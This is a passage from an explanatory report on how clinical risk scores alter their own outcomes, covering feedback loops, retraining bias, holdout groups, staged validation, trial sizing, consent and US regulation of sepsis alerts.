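When an alert leads to treatment that prevents a patient from deteriorating, the records show a high score and no deterioration. Anyone who later checks the score against those records will count the patient as a false alarm, which makes the score look less accurate.

On the invented ward, the score gives each of the 100 patients in the top group a risk of 24%. The table compares no treatment with the ward's usual treatment, which prevents a quarter of these patients' deteriorations, and with a harmful treatment that causes six more:

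| | No treatment | Usual treatment | Harmful treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top group: predicted risk | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Top group: observed risk | 24% | 18% | 30% |
| Deteriorations on the whole ward | 50 | 44 | 56 |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 41% | 54% |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The score and its predictions are the same in every column. With the usual treatment, the model seems to overestimate risk and to rank patients less well, even though the treatment prevented deterioration in six patients. With the harmful treatment, sensitivity and AUC improve. A committee that looked only at sensitivity and AUC would question the helpful programme and keep the harmful one.

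Acting on a prediction can make the predicted outcome less likely (a self-defeating prediction) or more likely (a self-fulfilling one). *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the pressure never falls, the warning looks wrong. The models that trigger the most effective treatments may therefore look the least accurate.

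The AUC can rise without patients being harmed. If an alert leads staff to transfer more patients to intensive care, as the CONCERN score apparently did, those transfers count as deteriorations. Even if no patients were sicker, six more transfers from the top group would raise the observed rate to 30% and the AUC to 0.78.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues suggest in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that successful treatment might help explain results like the Epic sepsis model's poor performance at Michigan. But treatment is unlikely to explain much of the gap between Epic's reported AUC of at least 0.76 and Michigan's 0.63. On the invented ward, staff would have to prevent three-quarters of the top group's deteriorations to lower the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64. An alert is also more likely to speed up treatment than to prevent sepsis.

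### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC shows whether a model helped or harmed patients. They call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse after a hospital starts using it. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC then stays the same or rises. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning and includes some models that help patients.

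Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital has given it to everyone, but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that uses the tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months, then treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited.

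With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the effect on the AUC is large:

| | Survive six months: everyone treated | Survive six months: only slow tumours treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. But its calibration gets worse, because it predicts 40% survival for the patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of them survive.

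The general result rests on strong assumptions. A single yes-or-no feature divides the patients into two groups of constant size. Before the model, the hospital treated either everybody or nobody, and afterwards it treats only one of the groups. Treatment therefore changes for one group alone. If that change widens the gap in outcomes between the groups, the AUC rises, and if it narrows the gap, the AUC falls. Someone who knows the old policy can then work out whether patients gained or lost:

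| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The ward example belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy example in the last. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 after the hospital adopted them. A high AUC in earlier validation did not rule out harm.

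### More than two groups, and mixed treatment before

The table can be wrong for real scores, because they sort patients into many groups. Suppose the ward's two lower groups swap sizes, so that 200 patients have a 2% risk, 700 have a 6% risk and 100 have a 24% risk. The hospital used to treat nobody and now treats everyone at 5% or above. The treatment is the one from an earlier section that works only early in an illness, so it halves deteriorations in the middle group, from 42 to 21, and does nothing for the top group. The AUC rises from 0.67 to 0.72. Under the table's first row, this rise would indicate harm, even though the treatment prevented 21 deteriorations.

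The table also fails if the hospital was already treating some patients and not others. Suppose staff on the original ward had been treating the 700 low-risk patients, which kept deteriorations in that group at 14 instead of 21. The hospital then uses the score to move the treatment to the top group, where it prevents 6 of the 24 deteriorations. The AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.68, and total deteriorations rise from 50 to 51. If withdrawing treatment had caused fewer than 6 extra deteriorations among the low-risk patients, both the AUC and the total would have fallen.

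Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave more complex cases to future work. They offer the table for looking back at a model that a hospital adopted without a proper test, not for evaluating new ones. Even that use is doubtful on a real ward, where staff treat some patients before any alert. Chance can also easily move an AUC by 0.04 when there are only about 50 events.

### Calibrated before and after

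In their second theorem, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

Part of this result holds for any number of groups. A calibrated model's predicted risks add up to the expected number of events. If the same kinds of patients get the same scores before and after clinicians start acting on them, that sum stays the same, so the model can remain calibrated only if the expected number of events also stays the same. If acting on the scores prevents deteriorations, the model must therefore start to overestimate risk in at least one group.

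The stricter claim, that nothing changed for any group, depends on there being only two groups. The proof in the 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues relies on each predicted risk then belonging to exactly one kind of patient. In an earlier example, the ward's top group contained 50 medical patients, 18 of whom deteriorated, and 50 surgical patients, 6 of whom did. If a treatment prevents 6 deteriorations among the medical patients and causes 6 among the surgical ones, the total is still 24, so the model is calibrated with and without the treatment even though the treatment changed the outcomes of 12 patients.

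"Not useful" is also too strong. Suppose a hospital had been giving everyone on the ward a treatment that doesn't help the 700 low-risk patients, and the score led it to stop treating those 700. The number of deteriorations and the calibration would stay the same, but 17 or 18 patients would avoid a serious side effect. Reducing over-treatment is a good reason to use a score, but the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts.

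Observed calibration is never perfect. If 18 of the ward's 100 flagged patients deteriorate, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 27%, which includes the predicted 24%. So a calibration plot that still looks good after a hospital adopts a score is only weak evidence that using the score had no effect.

### Withdrawing treatment after a poor prognosis

Self-fulfilling predictions are most dangerous when doctors use them to decide who is beyond help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter their own outcomes, describes how a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention a related use in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use the Manchester score and similar tools partly to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

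In the neurocritical care study described earlier, nearly 70% of the patients the model classed as high risk survived to discharge. If doctors had withdrawn life support from all of them, most would probably have died, and the model would have looked right almost every time. The editorial *Advances in neurocritical care* calls for extra safeguards against this bias in prognostic models.

When patients lose treatment because of a poor prognosis, their records can't show which deaths were avoidable. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If 100 such patients die and 10 of them would have survived with treatment, the prophecy was transformative for those 10 and operative for the other 90. All 100 records show a poor prognosis followed by a death, so doctors who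 see only such cases can't learn that the prognosis was sometimes wrong.

Retraining can make the error permanent. In an invented example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with a chance of at least 10%. The transplant patients don't get it and die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital's data would never show it.

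*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced, or learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction of a poor outcome. This would help, but doctors probably persist with the patients who look strongest, so those patients' survival would overstate how much treatment could help the rest.

### Retraining on treated patients

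Hospitals have good reason to retrain a score as patients and practices change. But if doctors have been acting on the old score, the new data include the effects of their treatment. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a score that identifies a drug as a cause of emergency admissions. Doctors take high-risk patients off the drug, and admissions fall. If researchers then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes, the drug looks safer than it is.

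On the ward, consider a more powerful treatment that prevents three-quarters of deteriorations and seriously harms 6 in 100 patients. By the usual formula, the threshold is 0.06 / 0.75 = 8%. If the hospital retrains the model each year on the previous year's records, the top group's care alternates:

| Year | Predicted risk in the top group | Treated? | Observed risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | Yes | 6% |
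| 2 | 6% | No | 24% |
| 3 | 24% | Yes | 6% |

Every second year, the hospital leaves its sickest patients untreated because treatment worked well the year before, even though the model accurately summarizes its training data each time. In those years, for every 1,000 patients on the ward, 18 more deteriorate and 6 fewer have a serious side effect, which makes 12 more bad outcomes overall.

Liley and colleagues express this as a rule that turns each prediction into the next one:

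next predicted risk = h(current predicted risk)

The function h slopes downwards because a higher predicted risk leads to more treatment, which lowers the observed risk. If a small rise in predicted risk causes a larger fall in observed risk near the point where the two are equal (a slope steeper than −1), successive predictions swing between two values. If the fall is smaller than the rise, they can settle at a stable value.

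A risk score can settle on a stable, correct prediction and still lead to under-treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, it might settle at 30% after repeated retraining. That prediction is correct only because the patient gets milder treatment than an untreated risk of 50% would call for.

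Simulations suggest that the damage could be substantial after a single update. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston and simulated staff who acted on predictions. They set each model's threshold to keep sensitivity at 90%:

- A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
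- A new model for death lost 8% to 15% if the researchers built it after a kidney injury model was already in use.
- When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The second result means that a hospital can spoil the data for a model it hasn't built yet. The ranges are wide because Vaid and colleagues varied how often staff followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. Real hospitals rarely know either figure in advance. The losses would be small for an alert that barely changes care, such as the Yale kidney alert.

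Researchers in Scotland faced this problem when they developed the fourth version of SPARRA, a national score for emergency admissions, while general practitioners could see the third version and might act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* identifies this as a practical difficulty for the update. Other health services may not have reached the stage of updating a score, since the review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests that many models in use have no plan for updates.

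### Holdout groups

The most direct remedy is to hide the score for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a holdout group, and to retrain the model on them alone. Staff treat these patients as they would if the score didn't exist, so the outcomes reflect the risk under ordinary care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that patients who had a visible score but received no treatment can't serve as a substitute. Staff chose not to treat them after seeing their scores, so they differ from the patients who were treated.

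The obvious objection to a holdout group is that the people in it lose whatever benefit the score brings. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, add that the objection grows stronger once clinicians rely on a score and it becomes part of standard care. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) devote *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* to the question.

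Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout group confines the harm to a limited number of people, while the alternatives expose everyone to a score that is out of date or wrongly retrained. Suppose the ward with the powerful treatment has a holdout group of 4,000 patients, enough for a precise calibration curve at its event rate. If the score were hidden, at most about 48 of them would miss a net benefit, and fewer if staff noticed some of the sick patients anyway. In a hospital with 40,000 such patients a year, a retrained model that stopped treatment of the top group would deprive 480 of that benefit.

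The holdout is better in this comparison only if the score needs an update. If nothing else has changed, the hospital can keep the old score without losing anything. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that risks keep changing and prove that, if so, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout grows more slowly than the population. If the population is eight times as large, the cost is about four times as large.

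Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025) apply the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors give it mainly to women with high scores. In the published version, they recommend a holdout group of around 10,000 women. These women would still get the best care available without the score, but more of them would develop pre-eclampsia than if doctors had used the score.

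A holdout is easiest to justify when nobody has shown that a score helps, which is true of most hospital alerts. Hiding an unproven alert may even protect some patients. A holdout is much harder to justify when a good trial has shown that the alert saves lives, and in that case the hospital should keep the holdout group as small as it can.

A holdout group also works as a continuing randomised trial, because the hospital can compare its outcomes with everyone else's. But detecting small effects requires large groups. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives a formula for the number of people needed to detect whether predictions change outcomes. For a fall from 24% to 18%, the formula gives about 350 flagged patients in each group, but that provides only about an even chance of detecting the fall. An 80% chance requires roughly 720 in each group. With 100 alerts per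 1,000 patients, the ward would then need about 14,400 patients, half of them with the score hidden. When the two rates were nearly equal, Gower-Winter and Krempl could not reliably detect a difference even with 10,000 people in each group.

### Recording and modelling treatment

A simpler step is to record who saw each score, when they saw it and what they did next. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. Most other corrections for bias depend on such a record, though it doesn't remove any bias by itself. It also helps to explain an apparent drop in accuracy. Treatment that prevented the predicted events could explain the drop if staff acted on most alerts, but not if they ignored nearly all of them.

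Trying to correct the model by adding treatment as an input can make its apparent accuracy worse. Staff treat the patients who look most ill, so the model can learn to associate treatment with danger and raise a patient's predicted risk as soon as treatment starts. Ansari and colleagues point out that if the treatment works, the gap between prediction and outcome then grows.

Their own method estimates how many events the alerts prevented and adds them back:

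corrected positive predictive value = observed value + events prevented / number of alerts

For the ward with its usual treatment, this gives a risk without treatment of 18% + 6/100 = 24%. The same correction restores the sensitivity to 48%. In their simulations, treatment prompted by the alerts biased the observed sensitivity by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures closely tracked the true ones.

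Nobody can count prevented events, so Ansari and colleagues estimate the number from how many more patients received treatment and how well the treatment works. This estimate is the method's weak point. If a hospital assumes that its treatment prevents a quarter of events when it prevents none, and the observed rate has fallen to 18% because the patients are healthier, the correction will hide a real overestimate of risk. The method also covers only one prediction per patient, while many ward scores update at least hourly.

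Where the data allow, Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict risk under a stated treatment, which avoid some of these problems.

### Monitoring outcomes after launch

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that hospitals and regulators should monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, not accuracy alone. They think guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency still focuses mostly on predictive performance. A rule requiring a stable AUC could force a hospital to withdraw a score whose AUC fell because it was preventing deteriorations.

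Outcomes are hard to interpret too, because monitoring them has the weaknesses of any before-and-after comparison. If deaths don't fall, the model may still be accurate, but staff may not trust it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a cluster-randomised trial. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that trials are the best test, but warn that one can take several years, and the model may be out of date by then. *AI as an intervention* suggests trials that adapt as they run, and "micro-randomization", which repeatedly randomises whether a particular prompt appears.

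The event rate among patients without an alert is one measure of accuracy that remains useful without a holdout or a correction. If the score changes care only through its alerts, this rate doesn't depend on how well the treatment works. On the ward, 26 of the 900 patients without an alert deteriorate (2.9%), whether treatment of the top group helps or harms. If that rate rose to 5%, successful treatment couldn't be the reason, and the hospital would have reason to suspect that the score was missing more patients or that low scores were making staff less watchful.

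## What should be shown before a hospital acts on a score?

Once staff act on a score, its apparent accuracy is hard to interpret, so the best time to test it is before launch. The work has six stages, with the cheapest first. Each can reveal a problem that should stop the project, at least until someone fixes it.

| Stage | Question | Result that should stop the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the decision and the action | What will staff do differently, and can it help? | No effective action, or nobody free to take it |
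| Validate on past local patients | Are the predicted risks right, and do they come early enough? | No net benefit at the planned threshold |
| Run a silent trial | Does the score work on live data? | Inputs arrive too late, or most correct alerts follow treatment |
| Set the threshold and alert volume | Can staff answer the alerts? | A worthwhile threshold produces more alerts than staff can handle |
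| Test with a few users | Do staff understand the alert and respond as planned? | Staff misread the score, or treat without checking the patient |
| Compare outcomes | Are patients better off? | More deaths or serious harm, or no worthwhile benefit |

### Define the decision and the action

Yang and colleagues recommend specifying the patients, the stage of care, the outcome, the time horizon and how often the score updates. The stage of care determines which inputs the model can use. For example, a lactate result is a reasonable input for a score that sorts patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, but a poor one for a score meant to raise that suspicion.

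The hospital should also write down who will respond, how soon and with what. Doing this can end a project before anyone analyses data. Amusa and colleagues describe a Duke model that predicted which patients would be readmitted. Staff discussed the high-risk patients with case managers, but they could offer extra help for only about 25% of the flagged discharges. Resources were short and there was often no clear next step, and a more accurate model would not have solved either problem.

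### Validate on past local patients

The hospital then runs the finished model on its own records and checks ranking, calibration and net benefit, leaving out predictions made after staff had begun to act. It may be the first organisation other than the developer to run these checks. Amusa and colleagues cite a systematic review in which only about 10% of clinical prediction models had been externally validated.

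Setting the pass marks in advance helps. Eniolade did this for the five kidney disease models described earlier, using eight criteria worth up to 2 points each, including an AUC of at least 0.85 and a calibration error of at most 0.10 on the new patients. All five models had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on patients from the original dataset. On the 97 Boston patients, their AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.58, and none scored more than 4 points out of 16.

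Every model got 2 of its few checklist points because its code was public. Four apparently got 2 more for giving most patients a single definite answer, although most of those answers were wrong. A hospital should therefore require a model to meet every essential criterion, so that good documentation can't make up for poor calibration.

Analysts can also use past records to test the effect of missing data, by deleting values and counting how many alerts appear or disappear. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) suggest deciding in advance what a model should do when an input is unavailable, such as relying on vital signs alone if it can't read the clinical notes.

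### Run a silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data while clinicians can't see its output. Several studies in earlier sections worked this way, including Byrd and colleagues' test of the Deterioration Index.

The main reason to do this after a good result on past records is that stored records are tidier than live ones. Yang and colleagues point out that the times when a blood sample is collected, when its result is produced and when clinicians can see that result may be hours apart. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 06:00 and the result reaches the record at 08:30. If the database files the result under 06:00, a model tested on past data will seem to warn two and a half hours earlier than it could have. Laboratories also correct results, so the final value in the database may differ from the one the model would have received.

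A silent trial also shows what staff were doing when each alert would have appeared. In an earlier example, 16 of the invented ward's 24 correct alerts came after treatment had begun. If all 76 false alarms came before treatment, only 8 of the 84 alerts that could still change care, or 9.5%, would be correct. That is just below the 10% threshold, so the project should stop, even though the positive predictive value across all alerts is 24%.

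How long to run it depends on the number of events. If 1,000 patients like those on the ward pass through each month, four months would supply about 200 deteriorations, enough for a precise calibration curve, and about 400 alerts, enough to estimate the positive predictive value to within about 4 percentage points. A week would be enough to find a broken data feed.

The hospital should keep the records from the silent trial, because they serve the same purpose as a holdout group if it later needs to recalibrate the score.

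### Set the threshold and alert volume

The harms and benefits of the action determine the ideal threshold, and the silent trial shows how many alerts that threshold would produce. On the ward, 100 alerts a month at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours of staff time. Staff could probably manage that if the alerts were spread evenly, but some nights are busier than others, so the workload on the worst shifts is a better guide.

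Staff can also see far more alerts than there are patients who reach the threshold. The Yale kidney trial generated 226,316 alerts, including hidden ones, for 6,030 patients, according to NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists. That is about 38 per patient, because the pop-up kept returning until each clinician had responded to it.

Amusa and colleagues report override rates of 49% to 96% for some deployed models. They found that successful projects usually gave frontline clinicians a say in the threshold and in who receives the alert. Those clinicians can notice, for example, that a 7 a.m. alert would arrive during the nurses' handover.

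### Test with a few users

The next step is to show the alert to a small group of staff, first with invented cases and then on one ward for a few weeks. Observers can ask staff what they think a risk of 24% means and record what staff do after each alert. If nurses expect most flagged patients to deteriorate, or doctors order antibiotics without examining the patient, the hospital needs to change the display or the training before going further.

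At Duke, clinicians and data scientists worked together to design the display for a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch. Rapid response nurses used it to monitor high-risk patients, and the hospital ran repeated training sessions. Amusa and colleagues report high engagement among these nurses, but the published accounts give no figures for it.

A test in which staff treat 50 patients is too small to show that an alert is safe. Even if none of them has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, more than twice the rate on the invented ward.

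### How large does a trial need to be?

Suppose 5% of patients die and the hospital hopes that the alert will reduce this to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is

patients per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The trial needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.0001, or about 6,700, patients in each arm.

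That applies when the software randomises individual patients. A cluster-randomised trial needs more, because patients on the same ward share staff and routines, and so tend to have similar outcomes. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity. For wards with m patients each, the trial has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × intracluster correlation

With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.005, the factor is 1 + 199 × 0.005, or about 2. Enrolling more patients on each ward helps less than one might expect:

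| Design | Patients per arm | Wards per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual patients | 6,700 | – |
| Wards of 200 patients | 13,450 | 68 |
| Wards of 1,000 patients | 40,400 | 41 |

The trial needs at least 34 wards in each arm, however long it runs. Most hospitals don't have that many wards. The CONCERN trial had 37 units in each arm, drawn from four hospitals.

A trial can be smaller if it compares only the patients who reach the threshold, showing the alert for half of them and hiding it for the rest. On the invented ward, treatment lowers deteriorations among all patients from 5% to 4.4%, and detecting that difference would take about 19,500 patients per arm. A trial of flagged patients would need only the 720 per arm calculated in the previous section, and the hospital would find 720 flagged patients among about 7,200. This trial is smaller because it leaves out people whose care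 the alert doesn't change, but it can't detect harm to unflagged patients, such as false reassurance.

The Yale trial used this design, and its main outcome was also more common than death alone. Its researchers expected 24.5% of patients to die, need dialysis or have worsening kidney injury, and planned for 2,512 patients per group to detect a 20% relative reduction. NephJC reports that they then added 20% to the sample size in case the treatment of kidney injury changed during the trial. They randomised patients individually because a patient's doctors could change during a stay. Doctors could have applied what they learned from the alerts to patients without alerts, but the researchers found no sign that the alerts' effect changed over time.

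A stepped-wedge trial like SCREEN is often the practical way to test a whole programme, and it is useful even if it finds no benefit. Amusa and colleagues list a 12-month stepped-wedge trial in which an early warning system had no effect on mortality, intensive care admissions or length of stay. A hospital with that result could reasonably switch off the alert and use the staff time elsewhere.

### Consent and safety monitoring

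The Yale trial went ahead without patients' consent. US rules let an ethics board waive consent when a study carries no more than minimal risk and couldn't practicably be done without the waiver.

Asking every patient for consent would cause problems, because alerts appear within minutes, many of the patients are too ill to discuss research, and those who can consent are likely to be healthier than those who can't. When a trial randomises whole wards, a patient can refuse to let researchers use their data but can hardly avoid the ward's alerts.

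A hospital can switch on an alert for every patient without asking for their consent, and many have. If consent is required only when the hospital withholds the alert for half of them in a trial, the rule discourages the one design that could show whether the alert is harmful. I think this is a good argument for waiving consent when an alert only gives information, as long as the hospital tells patients about the trial and lets them opt out. The argument is much weaker when an alert starts a treatment by itself.

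A waiver makes safety monitoring more important. While the trial is running, an independent committee should see the deaths in each arm at each hospital. In the Yale trial, the overall death rates were identical, so a committee that looked only at the total would have had no reason for concern. Two months after enrolment began, the researchers added a formal test for differences between hospitals. NephJC notes that this was before the alerts started at any of the hospitals where harm later appeared, so the results there can't have prompted the test.

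Looking at each hospital separately will also produce false signals. If an alert has no effect and a committee tests six hospitals once each at the usual level, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will show apparent harm. Repeated testing raises that chance. The Yale team allowed for an interim analysis by requiring a P value of 0.04 or less for the main outcome, instead of 0.05. If a single hospital shows apparent harm, a sensible rule is to pause the alert there and review the patients' records before deciding whether the alert caused any deaths.

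Committees should also monitor what staff do, because a sharp rise in antibiotic use or intensive care transfers can appear within weeks, long before there are enough deaths to compare death rates.

### Which stages can a low-risk prompt skip?

Some prompts don't need all six stages. Suppose a hospital uses a score only to set the order in which a nurse visits patients she would see that morning anyway. A wrong score would make someone wait a little longer. The hospital could reasonably go from past records to a brief silent run and a small user test, and skip the outcome trial.

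The hospital should still define the action and check the score on local patients. Both steps take little effort, and if the score ranks patients badly, the sickest could be seen last on the round.

It is hard to tell in advance which uses of a score are low-risk. The Yale pop-up also seemed harmless. The wording of an alert matters less than what staff may do, or stop doing, because of it. A score that lets nurses take observations less often is riskier than it looks, because the patients it wrongly rates as safe are then checked less often. A hospital should also start again from the first stage if it uses an existing score for a new purpose, for example by linking a watch list to automatic antibiotic orders.

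### Must every model and every site have a trial?

Balcarcel and colleagues object that a trial can take years and the model may be out of date when it ends. The number of patients needed is another obstacle. If each of the 731 hospitals with the revised Epic sepsis model ran a trial of 13,400 patients, the trials would involve almost 10 million people. A hospital with 200 eligible patients a month would need more than five years to finish its trial, and would probably have bought a new version of the model by then.

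Finding out whether a programme works doesn't require that many trials. If good trials show that a particular response to a particular kind of alert saves lives, a new hospital mainly has to show that its score selects similar patients at a similar time and that its staff respond in the same way. It can do this in the first five stages. The hospital would need a new trial if it replaced a rapid response nurse with a pop-up, but not if it recalibrated the model, because the response is probably what helps patients.

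This reasoning depends on someone having run good trials. For most ward alerts, there is still too little evidence for other hospitals to rely on, so a hospital group about to launch an alert at several sites should randomise the order in which the sites start using it. That adds little to the cost of the launch, and the results would help hospitals that adopt the alert later.

### Reporting and appraisal guidelines

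Research groups have published standards for several of these stages. Three set out what a published study should report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether a study is sound:

| Guideline | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting of studies that develop a prediction model or evaluate its performance |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Appraisal of the quality, risk of bias and applicability of such models and studies |
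| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting of early clinical studies, in which a few clinicians use the system on real patients |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reporting of randomised trials of AI interventions |

TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI apply to ordinary regression as well as machine learning, so they cover the Deterioration Index. A related standard, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial protocols.

A study can follow a reporting guideline perfectly and still describe a useless score, but good reporting at least lets readers see that the score is useless. Amusa and colleagues found that studies of deployed models often left out the threshold, the update interval and the design of the display. Another hospital needs these details to copy a success or avoid a failure.

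### When US regulators treat an alert as a medical device

In the US, the first legal question is whether a score is a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software for clinicians if it meets four conditions, which the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information and offer recommendations without directing the clinician's judgement. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

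The current text dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced a version issued on 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance. It is not legally binding, but it describes how the agency intends to apply the law.

Ward alerts generally fail the last condition because, according to the guidance, clinicians facing an urgent decision don't have time to check the basis for the software's advice, and people in a hurry over-rely on automated advice. The FDA's slides for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), give two examples of software that counts as a device. One detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and sounds an alarm. The other reads hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements from the record and warns of deterioration.

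The 2026 text is more lenient towards less urgent decisions. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules on software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency's example is a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would stay under FDA oversight.

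### What the FDA asked of two sepsis products

The FDA created a category for sepsis software in April 2024, when it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the US company Prenosis. The authorisation letter (FDA, 2024) sets conditions for every product in the category. The manufacturer must test the software on representative patients whose data it did not use for training, justify how it decided who had sepsis, and report results for subgroups and study sites. It must also show that users can interpret the output correctly, check the effect of missing inputs, and monitor performance after the product goes on sale.

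These conditions overlap with the validation and user-testing stages. The letter also lists unnecessary treatment as a risk of a wrong high score. But it does not require the manufacturer to show that patients do better when clinicians use the software, and it leaves the hospital to determine how many alerts staff can handle.

A second product's clearance shows how the conditions work in practice. On 30 April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a sepsis alert from the New York company Bayesian Health, which had tested it on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The company aimed for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity met the target, at 89.5%, but sensitivity missed it. The alert flagged 185 of the 233 encounters with sepsis, or 79.4%, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%.

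The FDA cleared the product anyway, based on "the totality of device performance", according to the published summary. Of the 1,895 alerts in the study, 221 (11.7%) were correct. By the net benefit rule from an earlier section, an alert like this is useful only for actions worth taking at a risk below about 12%, such as a bedside check.

An alert counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so the sensitivity of 79.4% does not measure early warning. The model's inputs also include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, which can show that staff already suspect something. The summary gives no results for the model's performance before the first sign of treatment or for patients' outcomes.

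In the company's favour, doctors reviewed every encounter that might have involved sepsis, and a low positive predictive value is hard to avoid when only about 3% of encounters involve it. But the legal test was whether the product was substantially equivalent to ImmunoScore, which makes one prediction for a patient whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Bayesian Health product monitors adult patients throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, so the burden of false alarms is very different. FDA clearance therefore allows a company to sell an alert, but a hospital needs other evidence to decide whether to use it.

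### US rules on disclosing model details

Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required hospitals' certified record software to give users 31 details about any predictive tool it includes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The details include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known limits, the data behind it, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these "model cards" to a nutrition label.

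That requirement is about to end. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, adopted a rule called HTI-5. The rule eliminates the model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). It takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

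ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back, but it still removes the model card requirement. In the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that removing burdensome requirements gives developers more time for what hospitals need and lets more companies compete.

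A model card made the first two stages easier, though it was never a substitute for local validation. A hospital that knows a model's training population and its definition of sepsis can spot an obvious mismatch before spending months on a test. After December, hospitals that want these details will have to ask for them in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting them, but a small one may have to accept what the vendor offers.

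### European rules

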